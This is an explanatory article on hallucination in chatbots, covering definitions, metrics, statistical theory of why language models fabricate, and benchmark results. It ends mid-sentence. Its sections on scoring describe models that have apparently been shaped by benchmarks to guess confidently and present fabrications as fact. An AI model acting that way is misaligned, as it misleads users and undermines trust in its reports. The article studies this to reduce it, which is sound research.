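# Hallucination in conversational AI: how fabricated answers arise, what reduces them, and what harm they do to society

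## What a hallucination is and how a chatbot produces an answer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that answers people in dialogue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hallucinations occur on almost any subject and look no different from correct statements.

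*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team, and it produced three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three dates, also all wrong. A hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a title, quotation, court case or company policy, is more specifically called a fabrication.

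### From question to answer

When a user types the dissertation question into a commercial chatbot, the operator's software combines it with other text before sending it to the language model. The combined text begins with system instructions written by the operator, which the user usually cannot see. These instructions set such things as tone and permitted topics. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the new question. Everything in this text influences the output, including any mistake the user made earlier, such as naming the wrong university.

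The wording of a question also affects how often a model treats something invented as real. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six small open models with questions about tens of thousands of invented terms and events. The models treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of responses when asked directly whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists.

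Many chatbots can also search. The model outputs a query, and the software runs it against the web or the operator's own files and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A search would probably settle the dissertation question if it ran and returned the right page. Without a search, the model can draw only on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

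Then the model generates the answer. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (usually by a weighted random draw), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a complete answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is therefore a product of the single steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

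These probabilities measure how likely the text is, and none of them measures whether the finished sentence is true, although facts that appeared often in the training text tend to get a high probability. Nearly all of the probability for Einstein's birthday falls on one date, but for an obscure person's birthday it is spread over many, so the chatbot can give a different date each time. This is probably how it arrived at three birthdays for Kalai. Each token also affects the probabilities for the next, so a wrong word early on makes later words that fit it more likely. Many recent models use the same procedure to write out reasoning before the answer.

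Some operators check the draft before displaying it, while others display it unchecked. A second model may compare the draft with the retrieved passages, for instance, or a filter may block certain outputs. The interface shows the text in the same typeface whether the model assigned its words high or low probabilities, so a user who sees a dissertation title cannot tell how many other titles were nearly as likely.

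### What training puts into the model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters until it predicts the next word well. OpenAI points out that the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling errors disappear with enough text because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled pictures, but it could not work out each animal's birthday from any number of them. A pretrained model will still complete the words "was born on" with a date, because a date normally comes next.

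Post-training turns this text predictor into a chatbot that answers questions. Developers train it further on sample dialogues, people's ratings of competing answers, and automatically scored tasks. At this stage, a model can learn to abstain, either by declining a question or by outputting "I don't know". OpenAI says models learn this only partly, because most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for an abstention.

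Errors can enter at any of these points. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of 30 articles, sorts the causes into problems with the data, with training and with inference, when the model generates its answer. These groups can overlap. In one of the survey's examples, the older model GPT-3 produced fluent but fabricated prescriptions when given incomplete clinical prompts. The fault could lie in gaps in the data, in training that did not fit the task, or in the way the model filled out an incomplete prompt, and we can't tell which from the prescription alone.

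### Errors, guesses and lies

Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the documents an answer is supposed to rest on. The wrong birthdays were failures of factuality. If a shop's chatbot is given a returns policy that allows 30 days and tells a customer 60, that is a failure of faithfulness. An answer can have one of these qualities without the other, as when a summary adds a correct detail that appears nowhere in the article. Some surveys use more categories, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) has a separate one for faulty logic.

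A chatbot can also be faithful to its source and wrong. If it accurately repeats an out-of-date returns policy, the customer gets false information, but the model has invented nothing and the remedy is to replace the document. This kind of copied error is easy to recognise when the document is available for comparison, but much harder when the model answers from its parameters alone. A chatbot that repeats a popular misconception may be reproducing its training text accurately, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell this from invention. Tests of factual recall mostly count the answer as wrong in either case.

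Hallucinating differs from lying, because a liar thinks a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. A chatbot can produce three different birthdays without any such intention, simply by sampling from a probability distribution. It comes closer to lying when its instructions tell it to deny something.

A guess is a hallucination only if it is not marked as a guess. "She was born on 10 September" is a hallucination if the date is wrong, while "I have no reliable date, but my guess would be 10 September" is a speculative answer even if the date is wrong. The marker has to apply to the specific claim. A standing notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because it applies equally to both. Hedging every answer has the same problem. The useful property is calibration, which means that a model's confidence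 matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

### Confabulation and semantic illusion

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where a response is confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Other writers had required only that the error be plausible. Kim and colleagues object that nearly every output would meet that standard, because current models are fluent by default. They also argue that confident errors are more dangerous because the reader gets no cue to check them.

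Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by a rephrasing test. The experimenter takes a question that the model got wrong and asks it again in other words that add no hint, with different instructions and with different settings for the random draw. If any attempt produces the correct answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*, and the model probably lacks the information or cannot retrieve it. If no attempt succeeds but at least one expresses doubt, they label the result *expressed uncertainty* and do not count it as hallucination.

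This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A better prompt may correct a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably needs outside information or retraining. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods, they found semantic illusions far easier to correct.

However, the labels apply to questions, so a label may not fit a particular answer. Suppose a chatbot first answers a question with a confident falsehood, then says "I don't know" to one rewording, and never answers correctly. The question counts as expressed uncertainty, although the person who asked the original version received a hallucination in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, the formula also classifies an initial "I don't know" as a semantic illusion if some rewording produces the right answer.

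The results also depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. Kim and colleagues labelled factual questions for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions the models failed were labelled as confabulations, 62% as semantic illusions and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the apparent confabulations therefore occurred only when the instructions did not offer the models that option.

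In semantic illusions, "accessible" knowledge can still be hard for an ordinary user to reach. For the typical question of this type, only 17% of the rewordings drew the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation share as an upper limit, since one more rewording might have drawn out the right answer. The labels were fairly stable with about ten rewordings.

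### A word with several meanings

Few researchers have used the word so strictly. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% meant any factual error, with or without confidence, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers, before telling them about the new definitions. Twenty-three thought that hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the review of papers also suggests that most work does not make this distinction. Because definitions vary, two papers that each report a fall in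 hallucinations may have measured different things.

The term "hallucination" is confusing partly because its meaning has changed. Computer vision researchers once used it approvingly for filling in plausible detail in a blurred image. In language research, it first meant text unfaithful to its source, then came to include false statements about the world as large language models spread.

Researchers also disagree about whether "hallucination" is a good term. In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes that sense from the production of nonfactual text. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without any intent to deceive, though Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist after rephrasing. They cite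 an earlier study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication".

Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in a 2024 philosophy article. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, explains Harry Frankfurt's idea behind the term. A lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is up to and need not be false. On this view a chatbot's true statements are also bullshit, so the term is a poor label for errors in particular. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as metaphors that borrow from the human mind and explain nothing about the errors. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to talk of AI "mistakes".

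The critics have a point about public debate. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) includes hallucination among the terms that can carry different meanings for different audiences, and cites a headline about the claim that AI models hallucinate less than humans. That comparison makes sense only if the word means the same thing for both. A new name wouldn't change measured hallucination rates, though, because those depend on which answers researchers count and what they divide the count by.

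### Four rates from one hundred questions

In a hypothetical test, three chatbots each receive the same 100 factual questions. For each question, a chatbot answers correctly, gives a wrong answer without marking it as a guess, or declines to answer.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 54 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 44 | 8 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 2 | 2 |
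| Accuracy: correct ÷ all questions | 50% | 54% | 90% |
| Error rate: wrong ÷ all questions | 20% | 44% | 8% |
| Abstention rate: abstentions ÷ all questions | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 40% | 96% | 80% |

Chatbot B gives the same answers as chatbot A, except that it guesses on 28 questions where A abstains. Four of the guesses are right and 24 are wrong, so B has higher accuracy but makes more than twice as many false statements. Real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports an accuracy of 24% for its older model o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model's error rate was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it abstained on about half of the questions.

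The last row of the table uses the hallucination rate from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. This rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the correct one, and can be mistaken for the share of all answers that are false. Chatbot C makes the fewest false statements of the three, but its hallucination rate is twice that of A because it seldom abstains on the few questions it cannot answer.

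AA-Omniscience also has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. If a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so they lower the rate.

Other works define the hallucination rate differently. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, which is the error rate in the table and would give chatbot A 20%. It also reports wrong answers as a share of answers given, which is 20 out of 70, or 29%, for A. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, divides confident wrong answers by all incorrect responses, including refusals. This gives A 40%, as in AA-Omniscience, but the test recognises refusals by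 searching for stock phrases, so it could count an unusually worded refusal as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen count every response that is not an abstention. This would not make sense for ordinary questions, but it works for theirs because they ask about things that do not exist, so no description can be correct.

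## Theory: why language models fabricate and whether they must

Mathematical work on hallucination has gone in two directions. Learning theorists study how often a model must produce false statements when it has learned from a limited amount of text. Computability theorists study whether any program could answer every possible question correctly. Both groups have claimed in paper titles that language models must hallucinate, but they are writing about different errors. Only the learning theory is very relevant to errors such as invented birthdays and dissertation titles.

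*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the most developed statistical account of why language models fabricate. It argues that pretraining leads models to make false statements even when the training text contains none. Later training could remove many of them, but developers mostly judge models by tests that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

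### Generating text and judging it

Any language model can also serve as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a cutoff. A model that rarely generates errors must assign them little probability, so it should make a good classifier. Therefore, if no classifier can separate true statements of some kind from false ones, a model that imitates its training text will generate false ones.

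Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that contains no errors, so $p(E)=0$. The pretrained model has a distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(E)$, is the probability that it generates a text from $E$.

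The judge faces a test in which half of the examples come from the training distribution and half are random members of $E$. It accepts a text $x$ if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of examples that it misjudges. Theorem 1 is then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

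The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, $\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$, is the gap between how often the model generates texts in $T$, the set that the judge accepts, and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from the way the test weights its examples. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. In the test, that error has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$, so the model generates such errors at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts them. The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose these make up 10% of the training distribution. If $\delta$ is small, the model must also assign about 10% of its probability to texts below the cutoff. Valid texts can account for little of this, because there are few of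 them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of calibration, which in the theorem means that the model generates certain texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. The word usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A small $\delta$ does not show that a model is good, since a useless model that gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of exactly zero.

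The theorem covers any error that a judge would find hard to spot, including errors caused by a model's design. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models complete both sentences correctly, but they process tokens rather than letters, which makes it harder for them to count the letters in a word.

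### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Another reason birthdays are hard to judge is that they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts as a set of prompts, each with one correct answer chosen at random from a list, so knowing one answer doesn't help with any other. The training text contains correct answers and some abstentions.

They call a prompt a *singleton* if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. Theorem 3 states that for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

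$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples are singletons. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term subtracts another half point. A perfectly calibrated model, with $\delta=0$, must therefore give a false birthday in at least 19% of its responses, which is close to the 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote. With only a million examples, the third term would be nearly 12 points, so the bound is informative only for large datasets. For national capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero because every capital appears many times. The bound then sets no meaningful minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong in practice.

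Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model with enough memory could store them, because they indicate how many facts never appeared at all. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because any of the 100 could have been caught last, and 20 of them would then have belonged to a species not found among the other 99. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the *missing mass*.

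By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, roughly 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A judge can do no better than guess at random on those questions, so it gets half of them wrong, or 10% of all examples. Theorem 1 doubles this to 20%.

The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this with an imaginary model that memorises every answer in its training text. For a person whose date is not in that text, the model abstains as often as the text does for that kind of question, and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most about the singleton rate. It makes no errors on the singletons, only on people it has no information about.

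The imaginary model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model produces "I don't know" as often as it appears in the training text. That rate depends on what the writers knew and has little to do with what the model failed to learn.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), considered a model that generates statements without any prompt and cannot abstain. It showed that the model's hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus its miscalibration and some small terms. One example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that generates such posts from scratch will nearly always produce false ones. If half of all such posts appear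 only once, a calibrated model will fabricate in about half of the posts it generates.

Kalai and Vempala assumed that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. They excluded facts that follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule. They wrote that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though doing so makes the model less calibrated. The *Nature* paper extends the theorem to prompts and abstentions, and connects it with the other causes of error that learning theorists study.

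### When guessing pays

These theorems apply to pretrained models, but people mostly use chatbots that have also been post-trained. Kalai and colleagues explain why hallucination survives post-training by looking at the tests that developers use. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave very little.

The effect of such scoring is easy to calculate. Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability $q$ of being right can expect to score $q-(1-q)L$ by answering. This is better than the zero it would get for abstaining when

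$$q>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If wrong answers lose no points, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how much the scoring matters. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table shows both models' scores under different penalties for wrong answers, in points per 100 questions.

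| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5.25 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

The ranking reverses once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, which is the gap in correct answers (2 percentage points) divided by the gap in wrong ones (49 percentage points). With a penalty of one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini is far ahead, but a program that always abstained would score zero and beat both models. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% needed to break even at that penalty.

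Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini and found a similar pattern. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. o4-mini's lead in accuracy disappeared when the researchers instructed both models to guess, so the lead probably came from its willingness to guess rather than better recall.

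The calculation shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much test scores have shaped actual models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models with these scores in mind. That is plausible, but they did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often it guessed. OpenAI also describes the influence as indirect and says that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations.

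### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by a very different route. It treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes with an output. It also assumes a "ground truth" function that gives the one correct output for every possible input. By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

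The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the models in some family, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Number all possible questions in the same way.
2. Give question 0 to model 0, and define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs.
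3. Do the same with question 1 and model 1, question 2 and model 2, and so on through the list.

Every model in the list is now wrong on at least one question, and a small change makes each of them wrong on infinitely many. For each question n, we define the correct answer as something that none of models 0 to n outputs. Model 5, for example, then fails on question 5 and every question after it. Since the list can consist of a single model, Xu and colleagues conclude that for any computable model, some ground truth exists on which it hallucinates. They add that prompting or reasoning alone cannot eliminate hallucination in any model.

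The proof's weak point is its ground truth, which is constructed specifically to contradict the models. The questions people ask chatbots need not have answers like that. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, but these require a great deal of computation. One is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters, and at a length of 30 there are more than a billion. Recalling someone's birthday takes far less computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive information from outside sources such as databases.

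Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs and still do so rarely, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone asks one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and calls hallucination pervasive because it occurs on infinitely many inputs, but that conclusion does not follow. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that with enough good training data, and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. Xu's theorem still holds, but they argue that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause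 lies in the data or the algorithm.

This result does not contradict the singleton bound, because it assumes that the necessary data exist. Many obscure birthdays do not appear in any text that a developer could collect.

### Abstention and its price

OpenAI's simpler reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is consistent with Theorem 1, as an extreme case shows. Suppose that 5% of the responses in the training text are "I don't know", and a model gives this response to everything. It never makes a false statement. Its $\delta$ is also high, at 0.95, because it generates "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 5%, and a $\delta$ this large brings the theorem's lower bound down to zero. Post-training can therefore reduce hallucination by moving the model away from the distribution of its training text. The resulting chatbot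 could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense if it abstains on the questions it would probably get wrong.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, so they limit their claim to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts even silence or refusal as a failure. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produced would contradict the request, but a refusal asserts nothing false. The example therefore shows a limit on completing tasks, not on avoiding hallucination.

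The SimpleQA re-run gives one estimate of how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid false ones. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When told to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. Abstaining therefore lost it about six correct answers per hundred questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones. That is a good trade for most purposes, although it left 63% of the questions unanswered.

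A model also has to determine when to abstain, which OpenAI argues can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate its confidence each time. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that limited memory makes abstaining harder. In principle, a model could avoid false statements by treating everything it has not learned as false, but it would then need to store exactly which facts it had learned. If true facts are scattered at random among a vast number of plausible statements, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false ones. Similarly, a doorman who can remember only the guests' initials will let in some strangers. On this account, a model can hallucinate even when the facts are finite in number and all appear in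 its training data.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to Kalai and Vempala's setting and define *innovation* as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They show that in this setting a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, so only a model that repeats its training statements is safe. More training data alone cannot prevent these hallucinations.

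The result depends on a narrow definition of truth. Das and Srivastava count a statement as a fact only if the source of the training data could have produced it. If that source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination. They also keep the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the model cannot infer new facts from old ones.

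Science depends on such inferences. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could almost never discover anything. They replace the assumption of equal likelihood with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If a statement on this frontier has probability $\gamma$ of being true, the model makes on average $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every false statement it generates there. That is one discovery per false statement at $\gamma=0.5$ and one per nine at $\gamma=0.1$.

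Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. The models consistently made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once, which also predicts hallucination. Suppressing every uncertain statement would presumably suppress these discoveries too, but marking such statements as conjectures would not.

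### Tests of the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the main experimental test of the link between rare facts and hallucination. They first trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on lists of facts about films. As the share of facts appearing exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows a slope of one half because the models' miscalibration also rose. The exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so Miao and Kearns treat the theory's bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, not a formula for predicting hallucination rates.

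They then trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. To test the claim that miscalibration can reduce hallucination, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training for one model, T5-Small. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, apparently because the model concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

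The results were less encouraging for two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is. Repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Their experiments support the theory for small models with artificial data, where the researchers know exactly how often each fact appears. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial chatbots can count how often facts appear in those chatbots' training data.

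Language models are notorious for inventing references, which is harder for the theory to explain. Kalai and Vempala reasoned that published works rarely appear only once in training data, because authors list them on their websites and CVs and several indexes record them. If so, there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. The invented references do not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate and leaves room for other causes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

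Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. They measured error by combining the true list of names with the model's list and calculating the share of names that appeared on only one. This error exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and was below 37% for highly cited ones. The pattern held for all three models and in all eight disciplines.

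This seems to fit the theory well, since rarely cited papers probably appear less often in training text. Zhong and colleagues searched two large open collections of such text and found almost no mentions of papers with four citations or fewer, although such a search can miss mentions that are formatted slightly differently. Kalai and Vempala may therefore have overestimated how often obscure papers appear.

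However, Zhong and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice version of the task and concluded from the results that most failures on obscure papers came from difficulty retrieving information, not from its absence. The singleton bound concerns information that a model never received, so it cannot explain these errors. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the models to return only a list of names, which left them little room to express doubt.

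Language models can also make errors by favouring common associations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a "shortcut", in which the model follows an association that was frequent in its training data even though the prompt points to a less frequent one. For example, a model asked about a little-known chemist who shares a name with a famous footballer might describe the footballer. This could happen even if the chemist's details appeared many times in the training data, because the footballer appeared far more often.

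## Benchmarks: how often current models fabricate

Benchmarks measure how often different models give false answers to the same questions. AA-Omniscience, from the company Artificial Analysis, is useful for this because it grades wrong answers and abstentions separately and has scores for the newest models.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of US wages.

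An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The agent also revised or removed unsuitable questions. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because that question tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

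Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores therefore measure how models perform near the limits of their knowledge. A model that gets 30% of these questions wrong would probably make errors far less often on everyday questions.

The models answer without web search or documents. Their instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers with each grade, the net score is

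$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores zero. Each wrong answer loses one point, so a model should expect to gain from answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstained on every question would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

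In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1. It removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It also added new questions and removed the 600 it had published in 2025, which developers could have used in training. The new set has 3,000 questions, and models score an average of 2 points lower on it.

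### The latest scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its "max" effort setting, which allows the most reasoning before an answer. The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

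Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a much lower hallucination rate, at 4% with medium effort, the lowest on the leaderboard. At high effort, its hallucination rate was 11%, with 58% accuracy and a net score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table compares Carbon at high effort with Fable, Claude Opus 5.5, and Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model. Some of the values are calculated from published ones and may be off by about a point, or by more for Fable's hallucination rate.

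| | Fable 5.2 (max) | Carbon (high) | Argon (high) | Opus 5.5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct ÷ all questions | 79% | 58% | 48% | 65% |
| Error rate: wrong ÷ all questions | 12% | 5% | 2% | 17% |
| Partially correct or abstained ÷ all questions | 9% | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 57% | 11% | 4% | 50% |
| Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 13% | 7% | 4% | 21% |
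| Net score | 67 | 54 | 46 | 48 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not rank in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in October, the same as Opus 5.5.

Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but its error rate is only two to three times as high, and it answers many more questions correctly. Which of these differences matters most depends on the user:

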